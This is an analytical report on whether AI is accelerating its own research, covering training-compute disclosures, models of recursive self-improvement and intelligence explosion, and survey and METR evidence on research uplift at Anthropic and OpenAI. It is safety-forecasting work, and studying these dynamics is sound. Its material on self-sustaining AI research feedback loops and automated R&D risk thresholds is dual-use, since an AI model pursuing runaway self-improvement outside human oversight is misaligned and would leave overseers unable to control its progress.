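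Most of Anthropic's models used far less training compute than the historical trend would predict. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since then, as Epoch AI estimates for the largest language models, a leading model in 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations. Most of Anthropic's models used about a fiftieth of that or less.

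Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Analysts calculate efficiency by dividing by compute, so overestimates would have made Anthropic's methods look less efficient than they were. If the errors have grown in recent years, they would also have made Anthropic's algorithmic progress look slower.

A good part of the progress came after pretraining. Kaplan compared pretraining losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. An estimate based on pretraining loss would miss most of o1's gain over GPT-4o.

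### Does this contradict scale dependence?

Kaplan's statement is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the idea, that algorithms have already outpaced compute and nothing will improve until training runs grow. Anthropic's models improved quickly with far less compute than outsiders expected. Ho had also noticed in February that capabilities had risen for a year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

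The statement is compatible with weaker versions of the claim that algorithmic gains need scale. "Under 10^26" is modest only by the standards of the largest companies, and could still be thousands of times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. Anthropic's methods might therefore work well at 10^25 operations and be nearly useless at 10^20. Even the extreme formula allows rapid progress at constant compute while A is smaller than T, as in the first two rows of the table above. Nobody outside the companies knows how far A still is below T.

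Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, since a small model may never succeed at a hard task and so have no success to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost more to run. The same training would presumably have helped GPT-2 much less.

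This gain may also have been a one-off. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as we would expect if Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, the recent pace depends heavily on one invention, much as earlier gains depended on the transformer.

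The word "most" also matters, because Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic used a Mythos model to help train one of its smaller ones. If so, the smaller model's own training compute understates the total compute needed to produce it.

In the other Anthropic disclosure that day, co-founder Sam McCandlish went further than Kaplan's data can support. He said progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The new figures make this more believable, because they show a company can advance the frontier without keeping to the old trend in training compute. But Anthropic made those advances while its total supply of chips was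 growing fast, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs small and use the extra chips for experiments, including large ones that show which ideas work at scale.

Davidson's test would distinguish between these possibilities. A company could train models with its methods from several different years, all at the same few sizes, and publish the results. If the newest methods outperform the older ones by a similar margin at every size, research can make up for a shortage of chips. If the margin nearly disappears at the smaller sizes, much of the progress that outsiders credit to algorithms still depends on having enough compute to use them.

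## When does AI research begin to accelerate itself?

If research can partly make up for a shortage of chips, recursive self-improvement might keep speeding up progress without more people or computing power. This depends on how much each improvement helps find the next one.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design an even better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess sixty years later.

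Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a 2008 post, which the forum page *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises. He expected that a process good at developing other processes would either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosive rise, when turned on itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement will be. If the first machine designs a successor that is one unit better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, then every machine designs something better than itself, as Good supposed, but the total gain never reaches two units. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that Good's conclusion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something else it needs.

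In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more an AI improves when it puts its gains back into improving itself, and illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor. The important number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor. At first, the number of neutrons rose after each pull and then levelled off. Once *k* reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

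Yudkowsky sketched what different returns would mean for AI:

- **Fizzle:** each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- **Combustion:** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which human inventors have kept growing roughly exponentially for decades.
- **Explosion:** an AI quickly turns each improvement into a larger one.

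Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution as evidence that intelligence may not become much harder to improve as it rises, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence about AI, because evolution doesn't search for improvements the way a research team does, and Yudkowsky called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The history of research is a better guide to how quickly research gets harder.

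### Fizzling, steady and accelerating progress

Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to show how AI research could accelerate itself. AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and each AI researcher writes one paper a month. When the researchers have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

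| | First doubling (1 researcher) | Second doubling (2 researchers) | Third doubling (4 researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fizzling** | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
| **Steady** | 2 papers, 2 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 8 papers, 2 months |
| **Accelerating** | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in all three cases, but progress still accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

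In the accelerating case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the model implies infinite efficiency. Eth and Davidson don't expect that, since progress would slow as it approached physical limits, but they think efficiency could increase a great deal first.

### The acceleration condition

The toy model assumes that AI already does everything. To find out what happens when people still do much of the work, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of it to forecast the effects of a compute slowdown, with experiment compute as the only input. Here the input is total research effort, R, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments:

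rate of improvement in A ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ how much extra effort helps. λ is often below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this is normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

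To keep the growth rate constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. That happens when

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/β

This ratio is the *return to research*. With a return of 2, for example, doubling research effort buys two doublings of efficiency.

The next step is to let AI contribute to research effort, and follow a 1% rise in efficiency around the loop:

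1. Better algorithms produce a more capable model. Call the rise in capability c%.
2. The more capable model adds to research effort. If effort rises by e% for every 1% of capability, it rises by e × c%.
3. The extra effort raises the top of the fraction by λ × e × c%, while the greater difficulty of new ideas raises the bottom by β%.

Progress speeds up if the top rises by more than the bottom, so λ × e × c has to be greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

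**return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1**

If the product is below 1, growth gradually slows unless someone adds people or chips. If it is exactly 1, growth stays constant, and if it is above 1, AI progress accelerates on its own.

Eth and Davidson's toy model is a special case in which research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. The last two terms therefore multiply to 1, and only the return to research matters. That return is about 0.6 in the fizzling case, 1 in the steady case and 1.7 in the accelerating case.

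### Was AI research past the threshold in mid-2026?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with the public data available by September 2026.

The return to research is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. Ho's 2024 study found that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute have also roughly tripled.

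They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute.

Almost nothing is known about the **response of research effort to capability**, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

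1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

Each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under the model's assumptions, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To see what has actually happened, the team compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity benefit from AI in software engineering. More recently, in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, the response was

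ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then a little under 0.6. At the threshold, 16 points would have brought almost a twelvefold increase in research effort.

### How reliable is the calculation?

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's own estimates, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also measures the uplift to labour, which is always larger than the resulting increase in total research effort, because research needs computing power as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At that weight, a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The response then falls from 9% to 3% per point, far below the threshold.

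The return to research could move the answer in either direction. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range widely, and the threshold moves with them. This table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and changes only the growth of efficiency:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
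| 3× a year (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× a year (benchmark scores) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× a year (all training, Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

The original 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration with Ho's tenfold estimate, but the 3% figure would still fall short in every row. The first row comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale dependence. It deserves some weight because the condition assumes fixed training compute, so algorithms that only help in larger runs wouldn't count.

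A separate check uses research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one ECI point is worth as much as 15–30% more copies of the same model. If companies spend efficiently, each point raises research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Reaching 15% per point would then take at least half the budget, or all of it if a point is worth only 15% more copies.

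No company publishes this share. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it can't have been more than 1% at the start. A company that devoted so little compute to AI researchers was almost certainly well below the threshold. The exact threshold is uncertain, though, because the 15–30% estimate combines two older studies of different tasks.

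The strongest reason to doubt the result is that AI's usefulness in research has probably been rising faster than its ECI score. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide this change. Suppose the first ten points raised research effort by a factor of 1.5, and the last six brought it to the full fourfold. Those last six points would have added about 16% each, just over the threshold, even though the average was 9%.

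The data are also several months old, so they predate the latest models and METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The calculation leaves out the extra chips that companies can buy with revenue from better models.

The calculation is decent evidence that AI research wasn't in self-sustaining acceleration over the period from early 2025 to mid-2026 as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

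### What other software research suggests

The return to research will matter even more once AI does most of the work. Eth and Davidson tried to estimate it from the history of several kinds of software. They define it as the number of times software doubles in performance for each doubling of all the research ever done on it, which gives the same ratio as before when both grow steadily. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI:

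| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the least reliable. Eth and Davidson compared the median algorithm's efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of research on algorithms.

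Eth and Davidson put the most weight on computer vision, and reported that Epoch AI's preliminary analysis of language models found a return at least as high. They then adjusted upwards, because the historical estimates mostly leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools. Including these might double the return. New abilities, as opposed to doing the same task with less compute, might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess was a return of 1 to 4.

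They cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a case where only software improves and computing power stays fixed. They gave a 30–60% chance that fully automated AI research would keep accelerating under those conditions. The range includes values above and below 1, so we can't tell even from this favourable reading of the history whether progress would accelerate.

There are good reasons to doubt that findings from these fields apply well to language models. The chess programs in the data didn't use deep learning, and neither do most programs for linear programming or logic problems. People improved them largely by finding cleverer ways to search or calculate, while much of the recent progress in language models has come from better data. Improvements to a chess program are also easier to test, because the program can simply play games, whereas a change to a language model may help with mathematics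 and do nothing for writing.

Computer vision is a closer match because it uses deep learning. But the vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a model to a given level, while the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson argue that the two have improved at similar rates, and an OpenAI study of vision found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. Measuring the amount of research is a harder problem. Epoch AI counted the people who had published papers on deep learning and vision, which treats a student's first paper as equal to a year's work by a leading researcher. The count also misses unpublished work inside companies, where much of the research on language models now happens.

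All this progress also took place while computers were getting faster, so some of it may have depended on growing scale, as the gains from the transformer seem to have. Eth and Davidson's downward adjustment is meant to allow for this, but it is based on their judgement of the size of the effect, not on data.

### Does full automation make the difference?

AI research can begin to accelerate itself before it is fully automated, although people often treat full automation as the starting point. Full automation also does not guarantee that the acceleration will sustain itself.

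Even partial automation speeds up research if it saves people time. Eth and Davidson describe a case where AI can do 95% of research tasks. People could then spend all their time on the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before. The overall speed-up would probably be smaller, since adding people to a task doesn't always make it go faster, but it could still be large. Stronger feedback can raise the level of activity without becoming self-sustaining, as in Fermi's reactor before *k* reached 1.

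People could also remain involved after the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar condition, which doesn't require the number of human researchers to be zero. It compares how much a gain in AI capability adds to later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Only the part of the gain that survives testing and makes it into the next model counts, so a company where people quickly check and adopt AI's ideas could have stronger feedback than a fully automated one whose ideas mostly fail.

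Suppose that AI does all the research and software is doubling every month, but the return to research is only 0.7. Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, although progress would be slowing the whole time. With a return of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

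Full automation would still matter a great deal because it would strengthen the loop. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency currently produces a little under 0.6 of a doubling in research effort. If AI did all the research, and effort rose in proportion to efficiency, it would produce a full doubling. The condition would then be that the return to research is greater than 1. A need for more experiment compute or for human judgement could keep the response below a full doubling, which would make the condition harder to meet.

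A large one-off speed-up could be dangerous even if the condition is never met. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then stops accelerating it. The curve of progress would keep the same shape, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### Could anyone tell when it happens?

Fast progress alone wouldn't show that the condition holds, because a company can improve its models quickly by hiring more people and buying more chips, even if the feedback from AI is weak. In Burtsev's model, the transition across the threshold is smooth, so a company just past it might look much the same as before for several generations of AI models. To detect the change, an outsider would need to know how much each generation helped build the next and how much harder further improvements had become.

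One measurement above 1 also wouldn't show that the acceleration will last, because each term in the condition can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the job it is good at and is then limited by the others. Imagine that training has two necessary stages, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute used by the second stage three times brings the total from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The total can never fall below 50, however much AI improves that stage. Some parts of the job also have a limit on how much they can improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

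Acceleration also doesn't have to lead to infinite capability, even in theory. The economists' version of the model reaches infinite capability in finite time whenever the product stays above 1, because it treats improvement as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that real improvements arrive in steps, since each new system takes time to design, train and test. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can happen in a year, and each one adds a finite amount. The growth rate could still rise every month, say from 10% to 20% to 30%, without capability becoming infinite in finite time.

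Finally, feedback may need to be measured across several companies together. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can be past the threshold when none of them is on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at its rival, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each company's own feedback is below 1, but the total is 1.1. A calculation based only on Anthropic's models and staff would leave out the feedback that passes through its competitors.

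## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The least certain term in the acceleration condition is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. People measuring this often misunderstand each other because they are measuring different things. AI may let a researcher write a piece of code ten times faster, but the researcher's useful output will rise by less, because part of the job isn't coding and some of the extra code isn't worth much. The company's overall progress will speed up by even less.

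### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), but the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

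The slowdown no longer applies, since the tools are now far better. The mistake in self-assessment is harder to dismiss, because these people did the work themselves and still overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 / 0.8).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but AI had become too popular for the design to work. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most, so the second trial's estimate is likely too low.

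### What technical staff say now

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about value as well as speed, because the two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour. Doing it by hand would have taken much longer, but the researcher might not have built it at all without AI, so the hours saved overstate the benefit.

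The median respondent to a METR survey reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den, a site for start-up investors. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those keenly interested in AI tools were presumably more likely to respond.

Anthropic's staff reported a higher gain, fourfold, with Claude Mythos Preview. If they were as overoptimistic as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true gain was about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether that correction still applies. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk from automated research. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

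Records of actual work don't settle the question either. METR (2026) analysed January transcripts from seven of its own technical staff using the coding tool Claude Code, and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on tasks where they used it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst thought the real productivity gain was much lower, because people choose to use AI where it helps most and some would never have done those tasks by hand.

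### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in earlier years. Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's time-horizon study, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies about research, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. In all of the models, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

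A simple version shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose that research output depends on coding and on everything else, and that extra coding can partly make up for a shortage of the rest:

research output = coding^s × other work^(1−s)

If coding rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is the weight of coding. That factor is 2.8 if coding has half the weight and 2 if it has a third.

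The opposite assumption is that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and the amount of code with it. An eightfold rise in code would require coding to have originally taken at least seven-eighths of the time. So either the proportions aren't fixed, AI has also sped up the other work, or much of the extra code contributes little.

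The last possibility is a serious one. A commenter on Kwa's post said they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in 300 million work events from 718 companies. AI tools made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise in proportion. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

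Those are mostly ordinary software companies, and an AI company may be better at using its own tools. But Anthropic has the same worry, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's account. Once Claude writes code faster than people can review it, review becomes the bottleneck. The eightfold figure is strong evidence of a large gain in coding, but Kwa's inference from coding to research depends on an assumption about quality that outsiders can't check.

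### A randomised comparison of two models

Even if nobody will work without AI, researchers can compare a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

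This design avoids two of the problems above, because everyone did the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI, and the result didn't depend on how fast people felt they were working. It doesn't measure the total uplift from AI, because the comparison group also had a strong model. A gain of 1.8 times between two models released four months apart would be remarkable if it held across research generally. But making a script faster is close to ideal work for current models, since anyone can time the result, and METR published the pilot as an unpolished note about a single task.

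### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

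The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
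| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also believable |

At the main rate, Anthropic made about two years of its former progress in one year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to what we can learn from the benchmarks.

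Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the result. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that the public never saw. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models fit that pattern poorly. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had recently published.

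The lower figure for all developers is a stronger reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so part of the acceleration would be an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own trend more trustworthy than the pooled one. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since OpenAI's progress on the index sped up a year earlier. Whatever the explanation, a doubling at one company doesn't mean the whole field has doubled its pace.

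AECI may also miss some of what matters for research. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably more useful inside the company than Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead. The score probably understates Model 2, and Mowshowitz suspects this is because Anthropic didn't give it a broad set of general skills.

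### How much of it comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was substantially uncertain about that figure. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If 80% applies to the extra progress, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9 in the main estimate, and would on its own have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation on the all-developer figure gives about 1.3. Both are real accelerations, but AI must be helping each researcher much more to produce the first than the second.

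Anthropic staff disagree about how much AI has contributed to faster research. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research this way. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12-fold. METR considered this very loose evidence.

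### What Anthropic redacted

Most of the evidence METR found most informative isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it aimed to protect details that could speed up other AI developers. METR could reveal that it had relied on redacted material, but not what that material showed. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

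Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. METR regards this as far from ideal, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access also had limits. It worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic dropped one planned check, on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

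Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, so it had a reason to appear to be improving fast. It also had a reason to appear slower, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic reaches that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

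The one error METR could document in Anthropic's public report was an understatement. In that report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic was less sure and said it was plausible that the speedup had passed a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR told readers that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

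On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers a labour uplift of about 10 from METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

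1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. If they used to supply half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, they now have to improve three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

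2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.

3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Cotra assumes that AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. After several months of this, the necessary uplift may be about 10.

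Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which each researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes outside. This is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of the work.

The reasoning is sound about the direction, but the number is very sensitive to the inputs. The table below covers only the first two steps and assumes that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth. The last column gives labour a weight of one-third, roughly the salary share of model development costs that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

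| AI's effect on overall progress | Necessary speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift, weight of one-half | Labour uplift, weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× | 14× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 27× |

The first row roughly follows from the all-developer figure if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and the second follows from Anthropic's own trend. An uplift of 2.6 would fit the survey results from the spring, but an uplift of 27 is more than twice what even Anthropic's staff estimate in polls. So if labour has a weight of only a third, it is hard to believe that AI alone has doubled overall progress.

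Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is close to the 12-fold average in the Slack polls. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because emoji votes are weak evidence and developers have misjudged their own speed before. A reasonable estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers between 3 and 10 times as productive, though accepting the upper end requires more trust in the redacted evidence.

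Even so, several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of the assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as stronger evidence for full automation being near than for progress continuing to accelerate afterwards.

### Faster researchers or automated ones?

METR's main estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant but that it's unclear how it applies to messier work. The same doubt applies to METR's time horizons. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard questions, which makes recent progress more difficult to measure.

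Salvaggio (2026) extends this objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that better results on tasks with checkable answers don't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Salvaggio also argues that agents running on the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, so adding more of them may not add much to the search.

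As evidence, Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents couldn't see the papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but did very badly at the research. They didn't choose good hypotheses, decide what evidence would answer the question, or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

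This is a good argument that those agents could not have replaced researchers, but a much weaker one against METR's estimate, which is mostly about AI helping people. If people choose the questions and AI does the engineering, research can go a lot faster even if the agents have no taste. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

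OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks came from the company's own research, so they are better evidence about everyday work than most benchmarks. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they have good reason to pick ones they expect the agents to complete. If staff handed over harder tasks in October than in March, the doubling understates the improvement.

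Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so the company evidently finds agents worth running even though they often fail.

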